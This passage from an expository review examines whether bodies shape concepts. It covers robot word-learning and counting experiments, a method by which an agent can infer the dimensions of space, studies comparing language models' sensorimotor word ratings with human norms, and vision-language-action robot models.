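Suppose "modi" was to name the ball. The experimenter showed the robot the ball on one side of a table and the cup on the other, twice each, so that it had to turn and look down in a different direction for each object. Then, with neither object in view, the experimenter drew the robot's attention to the place where the ball had been and said "modi." The robot saw each object once more in its usual place. Finally, the experimenter put both objects together in a new place and said "modi" again. The robot passed if it turned to the ball and reached for it.

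The controller had one group of artificial neurons for words, one for the look of objects, and one for posture, meaning the angles of the eyes, head and torso. Morse and colleagues linked words to postures and objects to postures, but did not link words to objects. The robot learned only how strong each link should be. When it heard "modi," activity spread to the posture in which it had heard the word before, and from there to the features of the ball it had seen in that posture. The robot then turned toward the ball even when the ball was in a new place.

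Morse and colleagues ran each condition 20 times, each time with a controller that started from random settings, and tested every controller four times. They then tried four of the five conditions on 64 toddlers of about 16 months, with 16 in each condition. While each toddler sat or stood on a parent's lap, the experimenter hid a cube with beads inside and a blue toy garlic press in buckets and named one of the two objects. Toddlers who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

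| Condition | Robot chose the named object | Toddlers chose the named object |
|---|---|---|
| Each object keeps its side, same posture throughout | 71% | 71% |
| Objects switch sides during the first showings | 46% | not tested |
| Posture changes while the word is spoken | 42% | 41% |
| Named object is visible, but in the other object's usual place | 42% | reliably below 50% |
| The same, with a change of posture for the naming | 61% | better than without the change, but not reliably above 50% |

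When a robot changed posture for the naming, either from standing to sitting or from sitting to standing, the change hurt learning if the word belonged with what the robot had seen earlier in that place. The change helped if it kept the word separate from what the robot had seen there. Morse and colleagues argue that this effect may be useful in ordinary life, because people usually experience the parts of one event in one posture, and a change of posture often marks the start of a different event.

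The robot needs posture because its design has no direct link between words and objects. A word is connected to an object only through a posture, so if two objects share the same postures, the robot can't use the word to pick one of them. A robot with a direct link might have done better when it sat down. The experiments show that a controller that ties everything to posture can learn words and use them in new places, but they don't show that a learner has to work this way.

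The results from toddlers are stronger evidence than those from the robot, because researchers designed the robot. Morse and colleagues derived the predictions about posture from the robot, and an earlier model of word learning had not made them. That model also linked words to objects through locations, but it didn't specify whether a location was relative to the body, and it stored the finished link without spatial information.

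The close match between the robot's and the children's percentages deserves less weight than the pattern across conditions. The researchers reported results for two learning rates and chose the lower one because it fitted the children best, but the pattern held at both. The paper also gives the robot's result in the fourth condition as 42% in the text and 36% beside the graph. The robot's improvement from a change of posture in the last condition is significant only on a one-sided test (t(38) = 1.87; a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about 2.02).

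The identical scores of 71% also hide a difference. If every child had a 71% chance of being right on each of four questions, the standard deviation of their scores would be

√(0.71 · 0.29 / 4) ≈ 0.23

The toddlers' standard deviation was 0.20, which is consistent with the average child having a moderately reliable memory of the word. The robot's was 0.41, close to the largest possible, which suggests that in most runs it had learned either the right link or the wrong one, and so was right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

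Morse and colleagues acknowledge that there are other explanations for the toddlers' results. Standing up in the middle of a game could distract a child, though distraction wouldn't easily explain why the change helped in the last condition. They also leave open whether the effect is limited to infants or continues in adults.

Even on the most favorable reading, these experiments vary the robot's posture but not the structure of its body. Any agent that must turn its sensors toward things, even a camera on a motorized stand, could use the direction it is facing to connect a word with an object. Once the robot has made that connection, it picks the same ball that a learner with a different body would pick.

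### Counting on a robot's fingers

Children often use their fingers when they learn to count. In 2019, researchers at Sheffield Hallam University and Stanford University asked whether the iCub robot's fingers could help a neural network recognize spoken numbers from one to nine. The network first learned to produce the right finger positions from a recording of a number, using joint angles from the robot's hands. It then learned to name the number while still producing the finger positions.

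The important comparison was with networks that learned something other than finger positions. One learned to represent each number as a row of nine switches with that many switched on, so three was 111000000. Another learned a set of random values for each number. These results are from the smallest of three training sets, which had 2,193 recordings and more small numbers than large ones.

| What the network learned with each number | Correct after one pass through the recordings | Correct at the end of training |
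|---|---|---|
| Random values | 40% | 85.1% |
| A row of switches | 54% | 86.4% |
| The robot's finger positions | 54% | 86.7% |

Finger positions gave the network a large early advantage, which shrank with training. Networks trained on all 27,884 recordings all ended at about 97%, including one that had learned nothing extra. The researchers compared this to children, who also tend to stop counting on their fingers as they gain experience.

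In most comparisons, though, the fingers and the row of switches worked about equally well, despite the iCub's hands using the same number of active motors for three as for four, and for eight as for nine. Switches are not a body, so both codes probably helped because they contain the size of the number, which makes four look more like five than like nine. Fingers are a convenient source of such a code for a child or a robot, but an engineer can also program one directly.

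All the networks, including the one with random values, learned the small numbers before the large ones, as children do. This is at least partly because the training set had eight times as many recordings of "one" as of "eight." The researchers' labels fixed the nine categories in advance, so the networks could differ in how quickly they learned those categories but could not form different ones.

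### How an agent can count the dimensions of space

Agents with different sensors may still agree about space, which would mean that their sensors don't shape everything they can learn. *Is there something out there?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) supports this by demonstrating a procedure by which a simulated organism, with arbitrary connections to its senses and muscles, could work out how many dimensions its surroundings have.

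Changes in position are special because an agent can cancel them by moving. *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) traces this idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré. If a lamp moves a meter away from an agent, the agent can restore its earlier view by moving a meter toward the lamp. If the lamp burns out instead, no movement will restore the view.

An agent can look for such changes without knowing what its sensors measure. It needs to count the independent ways in which its sensor readings can vary in each of three situations. Let m be the number when only the agent moves, e the number when only the surroundings change, and b the number when both change. Then the number of independent changes that either side can produce is

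d = m + e − b

The reason is the same as for counting the members of two clubs. Adding the lengths of the two membership lists counts people in both clubs twice, while a combined list counts them once, so the difference between the two totals is the number of people in both.

An agent with two light sensors and an eyelid sits on a straight rail, and a lamp can slide along the same rail. When both sensors read 30, moving the agent a centimeter toward the lamp changes the readings by (+2, +1), and closing the eyelid a little changes them by (−3, −3). The agent can therefore change the readings in m = 2 independent ways. Moving the lamp a centimeter toward the agent also changes them by (+2, +1), so the lamp can change them in e = 1 way. Together, the agent and lamp can change them in b = 2 independent ways, the most possible with two readings. The number of independent changes that either the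 agent or the lamp can produce alone is d = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

A second agent on the rail has five sensors and no eyelid. Its readings change in the same single way whether it moves or the lamp moves, so m, e and b are all 1, and d = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The two agents have different sensors and controls, but they get the same answer.

Here d is the number of independent movements, not the number of spatial dimensions. A rigid object in n-dimensional space has n(n + 1)/2 independent movements: one on a line, three on a flat surface (two directions and a turn), and six in ordinary space (three directions and three turns).

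In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tried an improved version of the procedure on a simulated rat's head. The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers, and nine lamps surrounded it. The program received 300 inputs that were random mixtures of the 90 sensor signals, and sent 300 commands that the simulation combined into 16 controls. The program had no information about which inputs came from an eye or which commands turned the head.

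With the lamps still, the program found that its commands could change the inputs in 14 independent ways. There were 16 controls, but in each eye the pupil and the eyelids both change only the amount of light coming in, so they count as one. With its commands held constant, the program found 27 ways, three for each of the nine lamps. Together there were 35. The calculation gives

14 + 27 − 35 = 6

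which is right for a space of three dimensions. The program could also work out which commands corresponded to these six movements. Random commands had made the parts of the head move in an uncoordinated way, whereas these commands moved the whole head as one rigid object. The program couldn't yet separate turns from movements in a straight line.

Philipona and colleagues also proved, more generally, that the way sensors encode the world doesn't affect which changes to an agent and its surroundings leave the sensor readings the same, provided that the sensors give access to the same information. For example, a lamp looks equally bright from every point on a sphere around it, whatever scale the light sensor uses.

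The condition about information matters because an agent with only one sensor can have readings that vary in only one way. For such an agent, m, e and b are all 1, so it will always conclude that d is 1, even in a three-dimensional space. Agents whose bodies meet the condition agree on d, but those with poorer bodies can get it wrong. The method also counts any change that the agent can cancel, whether or not it is a movement. If the lamp on the rail could also grow brighter and dimmer, the agent with the eyelid could cancel that too, so m, e and b would all be 2 and the agent would conclude that d is 2, though its world is a line.

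This is good evidence against the strongest version of the conceptualization thesis, on which differently built agents would disagree even about the basic structure of space. But the agents agree about rather little. An agent can sort changes in its readings into two categories, roughly changes of place and everything else, according to whether it can cancel them. This procedure doesn't identify up or front, the concepts that Lakoff and Johnson traced to the human body. A floating agent and one that doesn't float could agree that space has three dimensions, but the floating agent might have no use for a word like "up."

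The procedure also requires an agent that can move, or at least a record of one moving. It is therefore stronger evidence against the need for a human-like body than against the need for any body. The simulation also made the task easier by keeping the lamps still during the first stage, whereas an animal would have to find out for itself when its surroundings were at rest.

### Same task, different bodies

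*Lexical Consensus* (2026) describes artificial agents that learn names for pictures through a frozen visual system. The system already placed pictures of frogs, horses and ships in loose groups. The average distance between two pictures was 0.57 to 0.70 within a group and about 0.90 between groups. Every learner except the random guesser did worse as the categories it had to learn departed further from the visual system's own groups.

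A fixed set of senses made some categories harder for the agents to learn than others, which supports a mild version of the conceptualization thesis. But all the agents had the same visual system, so the experiment can't show whether agents with different eyes would find different categories hard.

Communication could also hide differences in categories that come from robots' bodies. In older simulations, one agent named a color and another guessed which one it meant, and this game led the agents to share color categories. Two robots with different cameras might also develop similar categories if they talked to each other or both learned from people. A test of whether bodies shape categories should therefore compare the robots before they have exchanged any words.

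*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) argues that visual representations come to resemble human ones when a learner has to cope with many varied and meaningful tasks. If so, learners that face different tasks should organize the same pictures differently, which researchers could measure. An agent's body affects which tasks it faces, so there is reason to expect some differences between agents with different bodies. For example, a robot with a suction gripper has to attend to smooth surfaces, while one with fingers has to find edges to hold. The paper leaves open whether the principle applies to learning through physical interaction.

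None of these experiments compares the categories formed by agents with clearly different bodies on the same task. The experiment with the reversed motor comes closest, but the symmetry of the bumps determined its outcome in advance.

Beer's agent would be a convenient place to start, because evolution used only circles 30 units wide and diamonds about 42 units wide. A controller could have earned the same score with a boundary anywhere between those widths. Researchers could evolve agents with different ray spacing, more rays, or a wider body, and then show them all the same set of blended shapes. They would need many runs for each body, since half of the original attempts fell short of 90% and controllers with identical bodies can differ by chance. If the boundaries for different bodies overlapped completely, these bodies would have made no difference to the category. If agents with widely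 spaced rays kept putting the boundary near 38 and the others near 33, while all of them still caught every circle and avoided every diamond, the body would have moved the boundary.

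## How much of human concepts do models without bodies recover?

Unlike Beer's agent, which has a body but no words, a language model can answer questions in words, though it has no body. Psychologists have asked thousands of people how they sense the things that words stand for, so researchers can easily ask a model the same questions and compare the answers.

### Pasta, noodles and roses

The Lancaster norms are the largest set of sensorimotor norms for English. For these norms, 3,500 people rated about 40,000 words by how strongly they experience what each word refers to, on a scale from 0 to 5. They gave separate ratings for six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body) and for actions of five parts of the body (hand or arm, foot or leg, mouth or throat, head, and torso). Each word therefore has eleven scores.

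Researchers can compare a model with people one number at a time, for example by checking whether both rank words by smell in the same order. This misses how the senses work together. Pasta and roses both have a smell, but people think pasta is more like noodles, which also look and taste like it. Representational similarity analysis, which Kim and colleagues applied to cards with animal names, takes the ratings together. Here are some invented ratings from one person, using three of the senses:

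| | Smell | Taste | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| noodles | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| roses | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The method treats each row as a point in space and measures the distances between points:

distance(pasta, roses) = √[(3 − 5)² + (5 − 0)² + (2 − 3)²] ≈ 5.5

Noodles and roses are about 4.6 apart, and pasta and noodles are 1 apart. The next step is to rank the pairs by distance for the person, do the same for a model, and compare the two rankings. With n pairs, and with d as the difference between a pair's two ranks, the similarity is

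ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n · (n² − 1)]

If a model gives every word half of the person's ratings, all the distances halve, but their ranking stays the same and ρ is 1. Another model rates smell as 4 for pasta, 2 for noodles and 5 for roses, and rates all three words 2 for taste and touch. It puts pasta closest to roses, and ρ is −0.5. The method therefore ignores the overall scale of a model's ratings and compares only how the words are arranged. The number of pairs rises from three with three words to 1,225 with fifty.

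### Four models from 2023

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from the Lancaster norms and from seven scales in the Glasgow norms, a set of word ratings by 829 people. The Glasgow scales measure how good, exciting, large, concrete and easy to imagine something is, how much control the word makes people feel, and whether they associate it with men or women. None of these scales is about a particular sense or movement.

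The models at first answered that they had no biological body and couldn't experience anything. The researchers then asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing, much as Speed and colleagues had asked blind people how strongly "people" do.

People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues measured how closely one person's ratings agreed with another's, then tested whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's at least as well.

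| Type of rating | Scales × models | Model as close to a person as people are to one another |
|---|---|---|
| No particular sense or movement | 7 × 4 = 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 6 × 4 = 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 5 × 4 = 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six matches on the senses and movement, and it matched people on all seven of the other scales. For sight, touch and the hand, its ratings were closer to a person's than two people's ratings were to each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 learned from millions of writers and its ratings may be something like an average. An average of many people's ratings usually agrees with each person better than they agree with each other, because individual quirks cancel out.

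Representational similarity was also lower for movement than for the general scales in all four models, by about 0.21 for OpenAI's models and more than 0.2 for Google's. For the senses, it was only about 0.02 lower than for the general scales in OpenAI's models, but more than 0.2 lower in Google's, which showed no reliable difference between the senses and movement.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may seldom write about how they move, leaving little text for a model to learn from, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. If the first is right, better descriptions of movement would help a model without a body. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

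GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. If images helped, the newer models should have improved most on scales related to sight. In people's ratings, how easy something is to imagine correlates strongly with how visible it is (0.69), while taste hardly correlates with visibility (0.01). How strongly a scale correlated with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because people can see most of the things they touch. But the companies didn't disclose what else they had changed between the models, and the researchers describe this analysis as a pilot.

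### Newer models, with and without images

OpenAI and Google have since replaced these four models. Xu and colleagues also tested a later one, DeepSeek-V3, and found that it matched people about as closely as GPT-4 did. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that the sensory ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o mostly followed the human pattern, whereas those of GPT-3.5 did not. GPT-4o rated hearing, touch and interoception higher than people did.

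Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales that covered the senses, movement, emotion, social life and quantities such as time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's. Because people disagree with one another, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.87. Larger models did better. In two small models that the researchers examined more closely, the senses remained the weak point.

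Later evidence on whether training on images helps is mixed. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, compared text-only Llama models with versions of the same models also trained on images. When both were given only text, the versions trained on images matched people's ratings of concreteness better. Chlapanis and colleagues made a similar comparison with two pairs of Qwen3 models and found the opposite. The text-only models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.70 and 0.51, compared with 0.52 and 0.46 for their image-trained counterparts. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested both kinds of model on over 1,700 questions about the senses and found no significant advantage for those trained on images.

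A text-only model and its image-trained counterpart may also differ in their text data or later training. Training on images probably helps with some ratings, but it doesn't reliably bring a model closer to people. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) cites further work in which text-only models captured what people experience better than image-trained ones did.

### The ratings are partly in the word vectors

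If text models rate taste or movement inaccurately, their training text may lack the information, or the models may contain it without expressing it in their answers. One way to find out is to look for the information directly in word vectors.

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected the eleven kinds of rating from Mandarin speakers. They took vectors that a program had learned from Chinese web pages and news, and looked for weights that would turn a word's vector into its rating:

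predicted rating = w₁ · e₁ + w₂ · e₂ + … + b

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the numbers in the vector, and each scale has its own weights. The researchers fitted the weights to nine tenths of the words and predicted the ratings of the rest, repeating this until they had a prediction for every word. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.62, and representational similarity was 0.54. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste, and the formula predicted 3.0. For "longing", people's rating for interoception was 4.2, and the formula predicted 3.6.

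Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, did much the same for 34,110 English words and phrases, using a small neural network instead of the weighted sum. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network's mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.6 and 0.8 points on the original scale of 0 to 5.

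Chen and colleagues found the lowest correlations for taste and smell (0.39 for taste, against 0.78 for sight), while Gupta and colleagues found the smallest errors there. Both results can be right, because over 80% of words in the Chinese norms score below 1 for taste, and the same is true for smell. A program that guesses a low number for nearly every word will make small errors, but it won't put the many low-scoring words in the right order. Small errors on taste are therefore weak evidence that a program has learned much about it.

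Gupta and colleagues also asked 281 students which of several invented words, such as "crilollering", they associated with each of eleven senses and parts of the body. The program's predictions agreed with the students' choices for six of the eleven, most strongly for interoception (0.73) and hearing (0.69). They did not agree reliably for touch or smell. Nobody has experienced what these words name, so the students and the program must both have relied on the words' form and their likeness to real words.

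These studies show that ordinary text contains a good deal of information about how people sense things, as one would expect if writers put their bodily experience into words. But the programs needed thousands of human ratings to find it, because nothing in the vectors marks one combination of numbers as taste and another as sight.

### Teaching a model to rate

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, directly on human ratings. Before fine-tuning, the model's representational similarity to people was only 0.19, and its ratings for sight were practically unrelated to people's (correlation −0.08). GPT-4 had been especially good at sight in Xu's experiment. The models differ in size and the researchers worded their questions differently, so a bad score in one such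 test is weak evidence about language models in general.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model further on the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words, with one example for each word on each scale, or 25,938 examples in all. They tested it on 1,572 other words.

| Further training | Similarity to people, English words | Similarity to people, Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings, senses and movement | 0.72 | 0.64 |
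| Dutch ratings, senses only | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The model can't have memorized the answers, because the test words were new to it. What it learned also carried over between languages, since Dutch ratings helped with English words and English ratings with Dutch ones. Training on the Dutch ratings improved the arrangement of English words by movement from 0.11 to 0.35, although those ratings covered only the senses. That needn't mean that the model had learned about movement. People's ratings for touch correlate with their ratings for the hand (0.48 in the Chinese norms), and their ratings for hearing correlate with those for the mouth (0.54). A model that gets better at rating touch will therefore get somewhat better at rating the hand.

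The researchers also trained a copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses, taken from the test of visual grounding described above. This improved its ratings much less. The copy did no better than before on five of the eleven scales, and the correlation between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 after training on English ratings. Wu and colleagues conclude that what a model learns depends on the form of the task. The difference could also come from the amount of training data, since the copy had only 800 questions, about a thirtieth of the number of English rating examples.

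In either case, the training shows that a model without a body can learn from a few thousand examples to report how people sense things. It doesn't show that the model processes anything else differently.

### Concepts from definitions

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them produce the word. Before each question, they showed the model examples of descriptions paired with the correct words. Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, found the exact word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24.

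A model could match a description to the right word by recalling the description from its training data. To test this, the researchers included a misleading example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a random word or string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other things, it gave the right word more often. The model was evidently using the other examples to work out what kind of answer was expected.

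The researchers then took the model's internal state for each description and compared these states with human judgments. When they assigned each thing to the category whose members had the most similar states, the result matched people's categories 91% of the time. They could use the states to predict people's ratings of particular features, such as the speed of animals, with a typical correlation of 0.82. The states also helped predict the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the same things.

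In one test, the model had to pick the odd one out of three things, as people had done from pictures. Choices based on the model's states matched people's 52% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and people's disagreement with one another sets a limit of about 68%, so the model got a little over half of the way from guessing to that limit. It did worst when people had chosen by color or texture. Blind and sighted people also agreed least about color when they sorted animals.

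Models that did well on the dictionary task also arranged things similarly to one another. This is good evidence that predicting text can produce much of the human arrangement of concepts. There is weaker evidence about how models use that arrangement. Ningyu Xu and colleagues note that language models write one piece of a word at a time and may not draw on the internal states that reflect this arrangement when they write.

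### A triangle that follows instructions

These comparisons are all between models and people. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, instead compared language models with a program that learned words only in order to act. The program controls a triangle on a small grid with colored balls, boxes and keys. It sees the squares nearby, and it can turn left or right, go forward, pick something up, drop it or open a door. It learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key". It started with no knowledge of language, so any similarity between its vectors for "avoid" and "escape from" came from learning to act.

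For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi listed the 15 others that the program represented most similarly, and did the same for several language models. The lists from Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek each overlapped with the program's list by about 0.7. The three models' lists overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93, and random vectors gave an overlap of 0.13. They take this as a sign that language, vision and action lead to partly shared representations.

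The design of the instructions explains part of the overlap. Six command phrases, three kinds of object and six colors make 108 instructions, so each instruction shares its command phrase with 17 others and its color with 17. If two models grouped each instruction with the same 17 others but ordered those 17 at random, they would share, on average, 15/17 of the nearest 15 and a proportionally smaller fraction of a shorter list.

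| Nearest instructions compared | Measured overlap with the three language models | Overlap if models agreed only on groups of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–5% | 6% |
| 5 | 24–25% | 29% |
| 10 | 46–47% | 59% |
| 15 | 68–70% | 88% |

The measured overlap is about four fifths of the calculated overlap in every row. We would expect this if the program and the language models grouped the instructions in roughly the same way, perhaps by command, with little agreement within the groups. This similarity is real but coarse, and it came from words that people had chosen.

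The program's learning was also less active than it sounds, because it copied the recorded moves of another program that already knew how to carry out each instruction. Like the imaginary learner that trains on a robot's recordings, it never found out what would have happened if it had made a different move. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar arrangements may not work the same way.

### Reporting how people sense things, and using it

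A model's rating of a concept is a report about how people see that concept. Most of the blind participants in Connolly's experiment could report the colors of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't sort them by color. A model might likewise rate sympathy as highly emotional without using that fact.

Chlapanis and colleagues tested this with a second kind of task. They gave their 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. The instructions came from a German study that had given people the same task, and included "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". Another language model sorted the answers into four types: things people sense or do, emotions and other inner states, social matters, and purely verbal associations. When two of the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand, the results barely changed.

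| | Inner states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 48% |

The researchers also checked whether models gave each type of answer for the same words as people did. The best of the 21 models reached an average correlation of 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. A second experiment with different words and answer types gave almost the same result, 0.37 compared with 0.92.

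On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human limit when rating the words and 32% when listing their properties. Their ratings evidently reflect that sympathy involves feeling, but the models don't mention feeling when they describe sympathy.

Some of the gap may be due to chatbot style. Two models trained only to predict text came closer to people (0.41 and 0.45) than the versions trained further to follow instructions (0.37 and 0.36). Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.27 to 0.34 when the researchers asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of, but all three leading models did worse when asked to recall moments when they had personally experienced the thing. None of these changes came close to closing the gap, nor did asking for twelve properties instead of four.

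Listing properties is itself a verbal task, and a model that lists synonyms for "grief" might still use what it knows about grief when it writes to someone in mourning. The experiment shows that knowledge a model can report doesn't always appear where people would use it.

*Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge* (2026) found a similar split with pictures. Eight models that accept images had to name the action that suits an object with movable parts. When the models chose which part to describe, one of the five possible actions came up only once in the 64 cases counted. When the researchers named the part, seven or all eight of the models gave that action. The models knew what one does with such a part but didn't apply that knowledge to the object in the picture, although naming the part also made the task easier by giving them information. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*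 (2026) lists misjudging what objects allow an agent to do and making errors in using tools among the persistent problems of current models.

A model's ratings can also understate what it has learned. In two small Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features that followed people's ratings on some scales more closely than the models' own ratings did. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) makes the related point that a model with weak sensory representations may be capable of better ones.

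A better test would ask questions that depend on sensory knowledge without mentioning the senses. For example, a good answer to "What should I wrap a camera lens in?" depends on how materials feel. Current models would probably answer this question well, because people have written plenty about cleaning lenses. The informative questions would be about pairs of things that people handle but rarely write about together.

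Models can clearly use what they have learned in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved major open problems. Models that sort mathematical objects and draw new conclusions about them have concepts of those objects, even though they have no bodies. This is strong evidence against the claim that no thinker can have any concept without a body. It doesn't show whether the models' concepts resemble a mathematician's, because checking a proof tests only whether each step follows. The models also learned from mathematics that people had written, so if Lakoff and Núñez are right that people understand numbers through movement, some of that understanding may have reached the models through the text. A proof about spheres is also no evidence that a model has the human concept of a ball, which may include how it feels to catch one.

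## Do robots run by large models have bodies in the relevant sense?

Engineers have connected large models to robots, so a network that learned about cups from text and photographs can now direct a robot to pick one up. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, argue that such robots are only "weakly embodied", because the form and movement of their bodies make little difference to what they do. The work they reviewed dates from 2022 to 2024, and some of their objections no longer apply to newer robots.

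### From camera images to a movement

Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. Its largest part started as Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters, already trained on text and images. Such a model can describe a photograph of a cup but has never moved anything. The researchers attached a smaller network, with 860 million parameters, that turns the larger network's internal states into movements.

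They then trained the combination on recordings of robots at work. In many of these, a person operated the robot by remote control. Each recording pairs what the cameras and joints registered with the commands that came next, and training adjusts the network to raise

E[ log π(a | o, C) ]

Here o is the recent camera images and joint positions, C is the instruction, and a is the next 50 commands. The network gives those commands the probability π(a | o, C), and E is the average over all the recordings. The network thus learns to do what the recorded robot did in a similar situation. It also trains on first-person videos filmed by people and on ordinary questions about pictures.

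When the robot runs, the model receives images from up to four cameras, the joint positions, and text giving the task, such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". The smaller network starts from 50 random commands and refines them in five rounds into a smooth movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new batch.

### Where "cup", "left of" and "gently" come from

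A robot model's category "cup" and its knowledge of what people do with things come almost entirely from text and images, because robot recordings are far scarcer. π0.7 was much better than its predecessors at following unusual instructions such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", which requires some reasoning about what spoons are for. But these categories were made for human bodies. Hoffmann and Patni note that a chair is something to sit on only for an agent that can sit, which a robot arm can't. In their view, knowledge from the internet gives a robot at most an indirect, human-like embodiment.

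The network also first learns "left of" from captions and descriptions. A recording of the arm placing a spoon beside a fork, labeled "put the spoon to the left of the fork", can then teach it which movement goes with the phrase. "Gently" is harder to learn, since a photograph rarely shows how hard a hand is squeezing. The network can learn from text which things need gentle handling, and recordings can show slow, careful movements. But π0.7 senses only images and joint positions, so it gets little information about force.

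Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for words of this kind inside two earlier models. Part of each layer in such a network adds up a fixed set of vectors, with weights that depend on the input x:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

Each vector wᵢ makes certain words more likely, so researchers can label it by those words. In π0, about as many vectors had a recognizable theme after robot training as before, although the model no longer wrote any words. Fewer than a quarter of the vectors had switched to producing movements. In another model, OpenVLA, a category from text affected how a simulated arm moved. The arm moved 28% farther on average when researchers raised the weights of vectors with a "fast" theme than when they raised those of "slow" vectors, though the difference varied a lot with the settings.

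The recordings also contain information about verbs that pictures leave out. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) used 27,271 recordings of one type of robot arm, labeled with 17 verbs, to train programs to guess the verb from the arm's path, from the first and last camera images, or from both. The path added 0.059 bits of information about the verb beyond the images, and the images added 0.282 bits beyond the path. The path alone carried about 1.26 bits, so the images duplicated roughly 95% of it. Most of what the path added concerned "move" and "put", which can leave a scene looking much the same. For "fold", the path added nothing.

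So the movement of a body adds a little to the meaning of some verbs, at least for an arm with a simple gripper and no record of forces. Verbs such as "squeeze" or "rub" might show a larger effect. But the programs that extracted this information had no bodies and needed only recordings of the movement.

### Five ways a body can matter

Hoffmann and Patni hold that behavior should arise from a loop of controller, body and surroundings. In the robots they reviewed, they found that it came from the large model alone, and the body only connected sensors to motors. They support this with a checklist.

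The first item is body shape. A well-shaped body makes control easier, as McGeer's walking legs do, but arms with two-finger grippers help little in this way. Robots now have richer bodies. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's latest model can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a shelf. It can also tie knots with a five-fingered hand that moves in 22 independent ways. But controlling more joints is different from having a body that makes control easier, as the gripper filled with ground coffee does, so Hoffmann and Patni's objection still mostly holds.

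Hoffmann and Patni also object that large vision networks expect standard color images, which leaves no room for a specialized eye like the fly's. This is still true of π0.7, which resizes every image to 448 by 448 pixels. The use of touch is changing faster. Hoffmann and Patni expected touch to be difficult because the internet contains no touch data, because touch signals depend on the particular hand and sensor, and because recognizing things by touch requires exploratory movements. Gasgoo's *Let Robots "Understand by Touch" the World* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company BeingBeyond released a model that trains on touch together with vision and movement. Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026) reports that in November Robbyant, a subsidiary of Ant Group, released a touch model trained on nearly 5,000 hours of recordings from three kinds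 of sensor. Developers can evidently collect touch data, and using several kinds of sensor may make a model less dependent on any one of them, but recordings still don't let a model choose its own exploratory movements.

The same problem affects active perception, in which an agent moves to sense better. Hoffmann and Patni compare a robot that learns from remote-control recordings to the kitten in the carriage, although the robot does receive the motor commands. The operator may also have seen the scene from a different angle than the robot's camera, so the recorded movements may make less sense given what the camera saw.

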